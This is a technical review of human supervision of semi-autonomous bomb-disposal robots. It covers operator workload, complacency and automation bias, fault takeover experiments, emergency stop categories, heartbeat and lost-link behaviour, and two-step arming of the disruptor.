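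The operators' extra work improved the results, mainly when the robots got stuck. Operators and robots together found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 when the robots explored alone. Much of the difference came from one pair of missions in which the robots alone failed to get past a narrow gap and found 7 objects, while the operator and robots found 14. On another course, where the robots didn't get stuck, both versions found all 16.

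The workload result is limited evidence because it comes from only two operators, and the mission in which they could step in always came first. They were therefore new to the course in the harder condition and familiar with it in the easier one. The hands-off missions also relieved them of responsibility as well as work, since they didn't have to worry about whether to intervene. No EOD team would give up that responsibility near a bomb, so teams could not expect the same low workload in practice.

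### When autonomy lowers workload

The studies disagree less than they seem to. In the construction study, the robot took over precise movements that the novices found very hard. In the Army simulator, it took over steering along a route that someone had already planned. In both cases the operator exchanged a demanding task for a fairly easy one. The search-and-rescue operators had little steering to give up, and they took on a continuing series of decisions about several robots.

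Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Managing workload in human–robot interaction*, a review of earlier experiments, predict when automation will help most, using a theory that perceiving and understanding draw on different mental resources from responding. Automation reduces the number of responses an operator has to make, so they expect it to help most when responding is the problem. If the operator is struggling to see or understand the situation, a better display should help more. A technician who can't tell whether the gripper has caught a strap needs another camera angle, and handing the movement to the robot may reduce the technician's work without improving the view.

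The comparison also depends on how long the robot can work without attention. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator takes 8 seconds to check and approve a movement of any length. If one movement saves 40 seconds of steering, the operator saves 32 seconds overall. If the software divides the same job into ten movements that each save 4 seconds, the operator spends 80 seconds on checks to avoid 40 seconds of steering. The three participants in the Idaho minefield trial likewise found short turns more demanding.

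Near a bomb, short turns may still be right because they add checks. In that case, the designer should treat accuracy as the purpose of the autonomy and not promise the team a lighter workload. On the drive to the scene and back, longer turns also free the operator to study the camera pictures or talk to the team leader.

The number of switches between automatic and manual control is also worth recording. A technician who takes the controls every few seconds is doing the robot's job as well as their own, and has to work out the robot's position and direction each time. Frequent takeovers in one place, such as a doorway, suggest that the robot should routinely hand over control there, so that the operator can expect it. If takeovers are frequent everywhere, the automation may be too unreliable to be worth having, or the operator may not yet have seen enough of it to leave it alone. Both Australian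 operators had long experience with their robots, but watching the hands-off missions still made them more willing to let the robots work without intervention.

That willingness lowers workload, but it causes problems if it turns into inattention. One of the operators admitted to submitting some reports late because he had been distracted by watching the robots do clever things. The robots in these experiments mostly worked more or less as intended, so the results can't show how quickly someone with an easy job would notice a serious fault. Testing that requires experiments that make the automation fail, such as one with a telerobot for handling plutonium.

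## Noticing a fault and taking over

Suppose an arm is following an approved path towards a bag when a gripper finger catches the strap. The software doesn't recognise the problem and carries on. To take over, the operator must complete five steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Step | With the caught strap | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See the strap tighten | The operator is looking elsewhere or no longer expects faults |
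| Understand | Realise that the bag will move next | The operator has lost track of the arm |
| Decide | Stop now, or wait to see if the strap slips free | The operator waits too long or steps in needlessly |
| Act | Press stop | The operator reaches for the wrong control |
| Control by hand | Open the gripper and back the arm out | The operator is out of practice |

A plain stop skips several of the five steps, but a takeover needs all of them, so a takeover can't be more reliable than the least reliable step.

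### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explains why someone who only watches a machine is badly placed to take over when it fails. Her examples come mostly from industrial plants, where an operator monitors an automatic process and steps in when something unusual happens.

Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automated ones, whether or not people are good at this work.

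Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A practised plant operator can change a setting with a few actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. An operator who is out of practice overshoots and has to keep correcting, which makes it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, and they need more skill than usual then.

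The operator also needs to know how the process behaves and what it is doing now. People forget how a process behaves if they rarely have to think about it, and finding out what it is doing takes time. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking charge. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm can't do this.

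Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the designer automated a decision because computers make it better than people do, the operator has no good way to check it as it happens.

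Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by examples, and it fits some parts of bomb disposal better than others. An EOD operator who handles every contact with the device manually regularly practises the most delicate part of the job, so skill loss should be a smaller problem than in an automated plant. But Bainbridge also warns that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. An operator who drives the robot all the way to the bag learns how the tracks grip the floor and how much the video lags. With click-and-go driving, the operator may not use the manual controls until the robot is 3 m from the device. Driving a few metres by hand on open ground first would be sensible.

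### Why operators stop watching

The half-hour limit comes from experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. Military drone crews face a similar problem. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describe drone missions as often monotonous and cite an experiment in which people got worse at detecting threat warnings during a 32.4-minute simulated target search. They consider it unclear how widely that decline would occur.

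A robot arm usually finishes a movement in seconds, so its operator is more likely to be distracted than bored. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, in which people monitor automation less closely than they should. They found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. An EOD operator faces the same competition for attention when adjusting a camera or answering the team leader while the robot drives itself.

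Some of this inattention is reasonable. If the robot has driven down fifty corridors without trouble, an operator who stares at the screen throughout the fifty-first may be neglecting more useful work. But people watch less as the automation gets better, so a rare fault is likely to happen while the operator is looking elsewhere.

A designer can allow for this by lowering the speed limit. In the earlier example of driving under a veto, the robot had to stop within 3 m and the operator needed 4 seconds to stop it, so its limit was 0.75 m/s, assuming the operator was already watching. If the operator may look away for up to 4 seconds, the total becomes 8 seconds and the limit falls to 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 m/s (these numbers are illustrative).

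Automation can also hide a fault from an operator who is watching. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller may compensate for a growing problem until it no longer can. With the caught strap, the arm's controller may push harder to stay on its path, so the arm looks normal on the video while the pull on the bag increases. A display of motor effort would show this sooner than the camera, and a limit on effort could stop the arm without relying on the operator to notice.

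### Losing track of the robot

An operator who sees the fault may still not know where the arm is or what it was about to do. Researchers have tested whether more automation makes this worse. They expected a trade-off they call the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall farther: automation improves performance while it works, but the more of the job it does, the worse people perform when it fails.

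The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The average rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 when the automation worked, but −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the job manually. The average correlation between the degree of automation and situation awareness was −0.29. Results varied, and some experiments found no trade-off. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

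The harm seemed greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is a very strong correlation, but it appears to come from only two experiments, because the others did not measure manual performance after a breakdown.

When a bomb-disposal robot marks a suspicious object on the video, the operator still has to work out how the arm should get there. With assisted planning, the robot proposes a path for the arm, so the operator no longer does that work, even though they approve each path. One remedy is to have the operator choose between two or three paths, which requires some thought about the movement but takes longer.

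In one of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, Li, Wickens and colleagues tested a simulated robotic arm in routine and unexpected situations. As automation increased, routine performance improved, workload fell and situation awareness got worse. This pattern was clearer than in any of the other experiments.

Other researchers dispute that the lumberjack effect applies to real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had expert operators do realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that limitations in the simulation and its measures weakened that conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

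Their disagreement matters for EOD because technicians are trained professionals, like the operators in the simulator, but work from a few camera views under severe time pressure. Expertise may protect them from some of the effect. Designers should still expect the effect until a trial with technicians shows otherwise, because the consequences of being wrong are so serious.

### The plutonium-handling experiment

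In *Design of automation for telerobots*, Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) tested how operators recover when a remotely controlled robot's automation fails. In a simulation, ten students used the robot to handle plutonium at five levels of automation. The automation failed twice in each trial, and the student had to recover.

The levels ranged from Action Support, which resembles today's hand-controlled arms, to full automation. They included batch commanding, which resembles an arm preset, and "Supervisory Control" in Endsley and Kaber's narrow sense, the level closest to an EOD robot that acts unless the operator vetoes it.

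More automation reduced both task time and workload, but collisions were most frequent at the lowest and highest levels of automation. Recovery was slowest after full automation. It was significantly faster under Supervisory Control and did not differ significantly between Supervisory Control and batch commanding.

This is fairly good news for veto schemes. The students who only supervised recovered much better than people with no role at all, though a designer might expect little difference. They intervened often during Supervisory Control, which probably kept them familiar with the task. An operator who hasn't touched the controls for ten minutes may not recover as quickly.

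The similarity to batch commanding is weaker evidence because the experiment had only ten participants and could have missed a real difference. Even a small difference may matter near a bomb. One sentence about the times for Action Support contradicts the paper's discussion. It looks like a misprint, so that sentence alone is not a reliable basis for comparison.

For an EOD designer, the experiment's most important limitation is that a message announced each failure. The students didn't have to notice the problem themselves, so the experiment measured recovery but not detection. If an operator needs 6 seconds to notice a caught strap and 3 seconds to deal with it (illustrative numbers), this kind of experiment would record only the 3 seconds. Automation could make operators much slower to notice a fault without affecting the result.

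### Stepping in too early or too late

After noticing a problem, the operator must still choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late, a dilemma that Dekker and Woods described.

In one simulation, a single operator managed four armed drones. At the highest level of automation, called management by exception, the computer acted unless the operator objected. This level gave the best performance on several measures, but it also led to more incidents in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. Strong average performance is therefore a poor reason to let a machine take an irreversible action whenever the operator doesn't object.

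Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, examined whether expertise helps people decide when to step in. They had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had moderate experience or knowledge of AI and robotics but were new to the simulator, and five were experienced.

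Everyone watched the same recording of the robot in each tunnel until they chose to intervene. They could intervene only once, by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The run then ended, and the researchers simulated what happened next to measure how much ground the robot covered.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, usually after an obvious sign such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced people waited longer to see whether the robot would recover without help. They were also better at directing it away from trouble, whereas in one tunnel the novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage. Experienced and intermediate participants improved on the robot's performance, but novices made no significant difference.

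In another tunnel, the robot did better without human help. It ran into no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake. A robot moving normally in the wrong direction is harder to spot than one that has stopped, and an EOD operator would face the same difficulty if the arm were moving smoothly towards the wrong strap.

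The researchers treated all 108 runs as independent, although each person did four, so their significance tests make the results look more certain than they are. Participants also knew they had only one intervention, which may have encouraged them to save it.

Confidence did not reliably indicate ability. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Bomb-disposal instructors should therefore judge trainees by how they intervene, not by how confident they feel.

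Waiting is also less sensible near a bomb than in a tunnel. When Jiang and colleagues' robot got stuck, it lost time but usually did no harm, so an expert could wait to see whether it would recover. If an EOD operator waits to see whether a strap will slip free, the arm may move the bag. Near the device, if stopping is safe, the operator should stop the arm at the first doubt and investigate while it is still, even if a few stops turn out to be unnecessary.

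### Keeping the operator ready

Supporters of on-the-loop control can reply that the operator doesn't have to be a passive watcher. A designer can give the operator useful work, build in warnings of trouble and make sure the operator practises.

The plutonium experiment somewhat supports active supervision, because the students who often intervened also recovered well. In the Army simulation in the previous section, students also had better situation awareness when the robot followed its route by itself than when they steered it. Supervision can evidently free people to pay attention to the task. Whether they do probably depends on what else they have to do, and in the Australian search missions, being able to intervene greatly increased the operators' workload.

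A designer can also have the robot hand control back to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* cites earlier experiments establishing that this can prevent complacency, and reproduces the effect in a computer simulation of human performance. On an EOD robot, the handover could happen at a planned halt on the platform, well away from the bag, but it would be foolish to hand back control halfway along a staircase just to keep the operator alert.

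Warnings more directly address the problem of noticing a fault. Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help rather than spotting trouble themselves. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested warning indicators on a simulated disaster site. They recruited 16 university staff and students and analysed the results of 14. One of the two they excluded had refused to use the autonomous mode because she had "zero trust in any robot system".

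Each participant did two five-minute missions, one with the indicators and one without. During both, they searched for victims and repeatedly compared pairs of three-dimensional shapes. The robot followed a planned route unless the participant switched to manual control. The indicators gave scores for radiation, interference with the robot's laser scanner and signs of human activity such as personal belongings. A warning sounded when a score rose.

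With the indicators, participants switched modes significantly faster after something changed. They also reported lower workload on NASA-TLX and more trust in their own understanding of the situation. However, the indicators did not significantly improve how many victims they found, how often they got the robot to the finish or how well they compared shapes.

Even the positive results are tentative. Ruan and colleagues compared 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests, saying the study was exploratory. The simplest correction would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004 (0.05 ÷ 12). Their smallest p-value was 0.007, for workload, so none of the results would be significant. The researchers had also told participants what the indicators meant and recommended switching to manual control when the situation changed. An unexpected fault may have no indicator,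 and the operator may not know how to respond.

Some participants waited for the three-second warning sound to finish before they switched. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s, for example, would travel 1.5 m in that time. An EOD robot's warning should be short, or at least stop as soon as the operator touches the controls. Ruan and colleagues suggest vibrating the joystick.

A warning tells the operator that something is wrong, but a good display can also help the operator understand it. NASA slides on automation propose reducing the problems of high automation through transparency, which means letting the operator see what the automation is doing. The lumberjack meta-analysis found no benefit from better displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out. A display for a robot arm could reasonably show the planned path, the arm's current position and the force on the gripper together.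 If the arm leaves its path or the force rises, the operator can then see what has changed without remembering the plan.

Practice mainly helps with controlling the robot by hand. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift or, where that isn't possible, time on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Trainers can't rehearse faults nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she recommends teaching general strategies instead of set responses. An EOD trainer could have a technician take over an arm in an unfamiliar position with one camera missing, and vary the cause each time.

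This kind of training may not make the technician better at noticing faults, because complacency affects experts too. Experiencing automation failures during training may help more than practising manual control. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained participants that way, so their results may exaggerate the problems a well-trained team would have.

Stopping automatically may help more than any of these measures. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when it is simple and cheap, and on an EOD robot it often is. If the arm stops itself when the gripper meets unexpected resistance, the operator can study the pictures before moving anything. Taking over still requires understanding and skill, but the operator no longer has to do it within a few seconds. However, the robot has to recognise the fault, and an operator who relies on this protection may watch even less closely.

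On present evidence, a veto is reasonable for slow, reversible driving if the operator regularly takes part. The evidence doesn't support relying on a last-second takeover beside the bag. The experiments show that people can recover from an announced failure and may respond faster to a warning, but none tested whether an EOD operator would notice an unannounced fault in time.

### Approving without looking

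Requiring approval for every movement keeps the operator involved, but it may also train the operator to approve automatically. If, for example, one arm path in 200 is wrong and a job needs 15 movements, the operator will see a wrong path about once in 13 jobs. On the other jobs, approving without looking is quicker than a careful check and produces the same result.

Experiments show that people accept bad suggestions. Chen and colleagues describe one in which participants managed faults in a simulated system using an automated aid that was occasionally wrong. About half followed a wrong diagnosis. Parasuraman and Manzey call this automation bias. They found that experts are prone to it and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment also let the automation go ahead despite conflicts they should have caught.

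These experiments don't show that repeated approval was the cause. The participants may have found the errors hard to recognise, been short of time, or trusted the computer from the start. To isolate the effect of habit, researchers would have to compare people's early approvals with much later ones, using equally obvious errors. The MIT experiment with expert operators doesn't settle the question either. Participants had few collisions with assisted planning, but each used it for only six runs, probably too few for a habit to form.

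It still makes sense to require approval only for movements where a check is likely to matter. An operator who has just approved eight harmless camera adjustments may think no harder about the ninth request, even if it is to move the arm beside a suspect bag. The designer could let the robot adjust the camera on its own, or let it do so unless the operator vetoes the movement, and require approval only for arm movements.

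The designer can also make it harder for the operator to approve a plan without checking it. Before showing its plan, the software could have the operator mark on the video where the gripper should finish, then warn if the plan ends somewhere else. The operator would have to form an independent judgement, but this would add work. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer. Marking the finish point therefore makes sense for a movement that ends near the device, but would be a nuisance on every movement.

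Deliberately wrong plans, another idea for keeping operators alert, belong in training, where the instructor can show the technician afterwards which ones the technician missed. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting it. On real jobs, the control unit can record how long the operator takes to approve each path. If the preview lasts 4 seconds and the operator regularly approves after 1, the operator isn't watching it to the end. The software could disable the approval button until the preview finishes, but the operator could still look away.

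## Building the stop, the takeover and the lost-link behaviour

After the operator notices a fault and presses stop, the signal has to reach the robot, a circuit there has to act on it, and the motors have to halt without making the situation worse.

### From the button to the motors

The stop command needs to bypass the software that plans the arm's movements, because that software could freeze while the arm is moving and fail to process the command. A receiver on the robot should pass the stop signal to a simple safety circuit, which halts the motors whatever the planning software is doing.

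The US Defense Department's safety guide for unmanned systems, DoD (2021), recommends separating the override from the AI software for this reason, and adds that the override may need its own command path. A second radio for the stop is practical because commands are small. In Urgent Communications' *Mechanical personnel*, a researcher named Remley says that controlling a robot takes very little data, while video takes a lot. A slow, robust radio could still deliver a stop when the main link is too weak to carry video.

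The international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery*. Its third edition (2015) is still current, although ISO began a periodic review in October 2025. The standard covers machinery in general, but most of it suits a bomb-disposal robot. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must override all other functions in every operating mode. The machine must then stay stopped until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start anything moving.

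Staying stopped is especially important when the radio is unreliable. If the stop lasted only while the robot received the stop signal, a half-second dropout would let the arm carry on. A reset that resumed the old movement would be just as bad, because an operator who reset the robot to open the gripper would send the arm towards the bag. The robot should discard the old plan when it stops and require a new approval.

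ISO also requires that the operator be able to press the button without first considering what the stop will do. This is hard to achieve near a bomb, because the right way to stop depends on whether the arm is empty, holding something or leaning on a seat. The designer has to work out in advance how the robot should stop in each situation.

### Cutting the power or holding still

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. The current version, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), combines the sixth edition of 2016 with a later amendment, and IEC has a seventh edition in development. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of industrial arms, summarises them:

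- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the robot to a controlled stop, then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the robot to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop gives the least control over where the arm ends up, so it may not be the safest. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path while it slows down. If the operator approved a path that just clears a luggage rack, a category 0 stop could swing the arm into the rack.

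The joints also keep turning for a moment after the power is cut. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that the brakes on its arms are meant to hold a pose, not to slow a moving joint, and that frequent category 0 stops can wear them out. The company recommends category 1 unless category 0 is necessary.

An arm without brakes, or with worn ones, may sag when it loses power. If the T7's shoulder joint sagged by one degree with the arm fully extended to 2.2 m, the gripper would drop by 2.2 m × sin 1°, or nearly 4 cm. A gripper that needs power to keep squeezing would also let go. ISO notes that some equipment, such as brakes and the magnetic chucks that hold metal parts in place on machine tools, may have to keep working after an emergency stop. An EOD robot's gripper should also keep its hold, either by locking mechanically or by using a power supply that the stop leaves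 on.

A category 2 stop avoids sagging, but it relies on the motor controllers, which may be the part that failed. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for shutting down a machine in dangerous situations. ManualsLib's *Safety manual for robot*, which covers ABB's industrial arms, likewise offers only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

An EOD robot could sensibly use both a category 2 and a category 1 stop. Letting go of the hold-down button would pause the arm under power, which is enough when the operator only has a doubt. The emergency stop button would start a controlled stop and cut the power after a fixed time, such as half a second, even if the arm was still moving.

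Cases of uncommanded movement show why the robot needs brakes as well as a power cut. Gizmodo, citing a spokesperson for the manufacturer, reports three on SWORDS, an armed version of the Talon robot. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. Cutting the power might well have stopped the movements caused by bad wiring, but not the slide, which needed a brake that clamps when the power fails. Public reports of a bomb-disposal robot failing to stop on command are scarce, which may be as much because armies don't publish them as because the stops work well.

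### A signal whose absence stops the robot

A stop command may not reach the robot. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a regular message from the control unit that lets the robot keep moving. If the messages stop arriving, the robot stops.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes the heartbeat on Spot, a four-legged robot. In each exchange, the robot sends the controller a number, and the controller must return it with every binary digit flipped, so 1011 becomes 0100. Only a correct reply resets the robot's timer, and when the timer runs out, the robot cuts power to its motors. A faulty transmitter that keeps repeating an old message therefore can't keep the robot running.

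The company's software also offers a gentler stop, in which Spot tries to sit down before cutting the power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends this where possible, because a sudden power cut makes the robot drop. A tracked robot won't fall over when it loses power, but its arm might drop.

How well a heartbeat protects people depends on its settings. One of Spot's timers can be set as high as 65,530 seconds, more than 18 hours, and since software version 3.3 the robot can operate without the heartbeat service. A buyer should ask how long the robot keeps moving after the last message and whether anyone can turn the heartbeat off.

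A short timeout limits how far the robot travels after losing its link, but it also lets brief interruptions stop the robot repeatedly. A robot travelling at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² covers 1.25 m after the last message with a 1-second timeout, but only 0.55 m with a 0.3-second one. On the Maryland satellite link, which had occasional long delays, a 1-second timeout would have halted the underwater vehicle every few minutes. A designer can use two timeouts. The shorter one pauses the robot until the operator gives a new movement command, and the longer one starts the full lost-link behaviour.

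A heartbeat shows only that the control unit is working. The operator may have turned away or be looking at a frozen picture. The control unit should therefore send the heartbeat only while the operator is holding the stick or hold-down button and the newest video frame is recent, for example less than a second old.

The operator's hands may be free during an automatic drive, so the heartbeat can't depend on the operator holding a button. It should still depend on fresh video, because an operator who can't see the robot can't veto what it does.

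### When commands conflict

A DoD guide says an unmanned system must never override human control or refuse a request to regain it. This rule is easy to apply to a stop command, but harder to apply when the operator pushes the stick forward just after the robot's own sensor has halted it at the edge of a platform. The guide also says the robot should reject commands that are invalid in its current state and notify the operator immediately.

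A workable rule is that a stop command from either the operator or the robot overrides any movement command. If the operator thinks the sensor is wrong, as when the scanner in the Idaho trials registered grass as obstacles, they can use a separate control to switch off that one protection for a single movement. The operator still makes the final decision, but pushing the joystick is not enough to cancel a warning.

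Only one person at a time should be able to command movement. When control passes between two stations, DoD recommends that the first operator keep control until the second has confirmed receiving all the data needed to operate the robot. The first operator then sends a message telling the second to take over. The other technicians should still be able to stop the robot throughout.

### Taking over without a jump

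An arm that copies the operator's hand can lurch when the operator takes over from the software. The software has moved the arm while the operator's grip stayed still, so their positions no longer match. Suppose, for illustration, that the gripper is 40 cm in front of the robot but the grip's position corresponds to 25 cm. If the arm moves straight to the position set by the grip, it will jump back 15 cm.

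To prevent this, the robot can record both positions at the moment of takeover and respond only to changes from then on:

gripper position = gripper position at takeover + scale × (grip position now − grip position at takeover)

The bracket is zero at the moment of takeover, so the arm stays at 40 cm. If the scale is 0.5 and the operator moves the grip forward 4 cm, the gripper moves 2 cm, to 42 cm. The robot should record its own position instead of relying on the control unit's figure, which may be out of date if the link is slow. The same formula works for each direction of movement, but wrist rotation needs more care. If the gripper has rotated and the grip has not, the arm may turn in a direction the operator doesn't expect. The control unit should show the difference or help the operator line up the grip before taking over.

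The arm should also come to rest before the handover, because its speed may change suddenly if the operator takes over while it is moving. If the controller has been pushing harder and harder against a caught strap, resetting the motor effort to zero at once could release the stored force and make the arm spring back. The controller should reduce the effort gradually while the operator watches the force reading.

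The equivalent precaution for driving is to ignore the stick until the operator has let it return to the centre, so an operator who grabs it in a hurry can't accidentally drive the robot forward.

### Hold, retreat or continue

When the link fails, the robot can hold its position, retreat or continue its task. Holding is the simplest option and the easiest for the team to predict. When the robot is beside the bag, holding is nearly always the right choice, because an arm that stays still disturbs nothing.

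Holding a robot in place takes more than switching off its motors. DoD's list of hazards includes a ground vehicle that loses communications on a slope and keeps rolling until it hits someone. A robot that does hold its position can still block the only approach if it stops in a carriage doorway, and the team may then have to send in the person the robot was supposed to keep away.

A robot that retreats can clear the way and may regain the link. The patent application *Autonomous Behaviors for a Remote Vehicle* (Phillips, Rudakevych and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot that records points along its route and when it passed each one. If it loses contact, it drives through the points in reverse order. Another patent, *Mobile robot and method of operating thereof*, covers a robot that goes back only as far as the last place it had contact. Patents describe designs but don't show how well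 those designs work in service.

The shorter retreat is usually preferable near a bomb because the robot moves less while nobody can see what it is doing. At 0.5 m/s with a 2-second timeout, the last point of contact is about a metre back. But returning there may not restore the link if the team has just switched on a jammer. The robot then needs a planned place to hold, so that it does not keep searching for a signal.

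Retreating, like using the T7's rewind function, is dangerous if the gripper is holding a strap. Someone may also have closed a door along the route or walked up behind the robot. DoD gives the example of a ground vehicle that backs out at reduced speed using rear obstacle sensors. An EOD robot should also check that its gripper is empty and its arm is clear before it retreats, and stay where it is if it can't tell.

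*When Good Comms Go Bad* examines less obvious ways for robots to recover communications, including heading for open space, higher ground or the last known position of the nearest teammate. These might help a group of search robots but suit bomb disposal less well, because a team that has lost sight of its robot needs to know where it will be.

Continuing makes sense when the team expects a brief loss of contact, for example as the robot passes behind a concrete pillar on an approved route. DoD recommends that a robot be able to tell a planned loss from an unexpected one. Continuing can also be safer than stopping if the robot is two steps from the top of a staircase. In both cases the robot should go no further than the next place where it can safely hold.

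A designer can combine these behaviours in stages. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example in which Spot records the event after 10 seconds without contact, starts to return after 15, cuts its motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. Contact at any stage resets the timer. If contact doesn't resume, Spot can travel for 10 seconds before its motors shut off, or 5 m at 0.5 m/s. Cutting power then might be fine on a platform, but it could leave an EOD robot halfway down the carriage steps. The stages should therefore depend on the robot's location as well as the time elapsed.

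The table shows how this might work for the suspicious bag on the train.

| What the robot is doing | Lost-link behaviour | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driving along the platform | Hold, then go back to the last point of contact | The robot has already mapped the ground |
| Passing behind a pillar as planned | Continue to the far side, within a time limit | The team expects the gap |
| Climbing into the carriage | Go to the nearer level surface and hold | The robot could slip or block the doorway |
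| Moving the arm above the bag | Stop the arm and hold | Any further movement could cause contact |
| Gripping the bag | Keep the grip and hold | Letting go or driving away would move the bag |
| Waiting with the disruptor armed | Disconnect the firing power and hold | Nobody can confirm that firing is still safe |

The robot also needs to have lost-link instructions at all times. Spot can operate without any, and if a controller has tied a set to its own period of control, Spot deletes them when it grants control to someone else. An EOD robot should not move after a handover until it has confirmed its lost-link instructions with the new operator.

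When the link returns, the robot may receive old commands that were queued, including repeated pushes of the stick. DoD suggests limiting how many undelivered messages remain valid, and for how long. The robot should discard the old commands, report its state and wait for a new command. The team should treat the robot as unsafe until someone has verified its state, including whether the disruptor is still armed.

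### Separate commands for the disruptor

A lost link should never fire the disruptor. If it did, an attacker could fire it with a jammer, and the team could fire it by accident by parking its own jammer too close. The operator also couldn't check whether the bag had moved or someone had walked into the line of fire.

The DoD guide recommends that firing require at least two independent messages in the right order. The operator arms the weapon and then fires it with separate actions, and neither message may originate on the robot. A single accidental press, corrupted message or software error on the robot then can't fire the weapon. The guide also recommends keeping power disconnected from the firing circuit until the operator intends to fire, which protects against an electrical short. These recommendations cover weapons and other forms of hazardous energy, so applying them to a disruptor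 is reasonable.

Arming and firing have to be physically different actions. If "arm" and "fire" appear one after the other in the same place on a touch-screen, a double tap could send both messages. Two switches are better, preferably with separate wiring inside the control unit so that one fault there can't produce both messages.

Both commands should also expire. DoD describes a drone that loses its link just after receiving an order to fire, so its state is uncertain when contact resumes. An EOD robot that loses contact after arming should disarm, and the operator should have to repeat both steps after reconnecting. The emergency stop should also disarm it. The guide covers many kinds of weapons and includes self-destruction among the possible ways to abort a mission, which is plainly unsuitable for a robot beside a suspect bag.

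### How often robots and radios fail

The best-known field figures on ground-robot failures are more than 20 years old. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) examined 44 failures from 13 studies of robots used for search and rescue or urban military operations. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours before failing, depending on what counted as a failure. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) gives the same range. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on ten studies covering 15 models, including robots used in the World Trade Center rescue effort. All three come from the same group and use overlapping data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

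If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of at least one during a job is:

chance of failure = 1 − e^(−job length ÷ average time between failures)

A robot that averages 6 hours between failures has about a 15% chance of failing during a one-hour job, and one that averages 20 hours has about a 5% chance. Most failures wouldn't disable the stop, but the control system was one of the two most common sources of physical failure, along with the parts that move the robot or handle objects, which is a good reason to keep the stop out of the main control system. Carlson also reports that, in two of the studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field, but this is less reassuring for EOD because nobody can walk up to a robot beside a bomb to repair it.

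An average failure rate can hide large differences between parts of a job. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* presents a way to include operating conditions in the calculation. Suppose a robot fails once every 20 hours on flat ground but once every 4 hours on stairs (illustrative numbers). For a job with 48 minutes on the flat and 12 on stairs, the expected number of failures is 0.8 ÷ 20 + 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.09, and more than half of that comes from the stairs.

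Today's robots are probably more reliable than those of 2004, but comparable field figures for the T4 or T7 do not appear to be public. An EOD unit can produce its own figures by recording operating hours and every failure, including those a technician fixed by restarting the robot.

Public data on radio failures are also old. *Conflicting signals can confuse rescue robots* (2007) reports that ten of the 14 rescue robots tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in August 2006 had communication problems caused by interference from other systems. InternetNews' *Clash of The Robots* reports that the ten stopped functioning altogether. Either way, the test shows that radio interference can be serious when several teams work in one place, but it doesn't give a failure rate for a single robot on an ordinary call-out.

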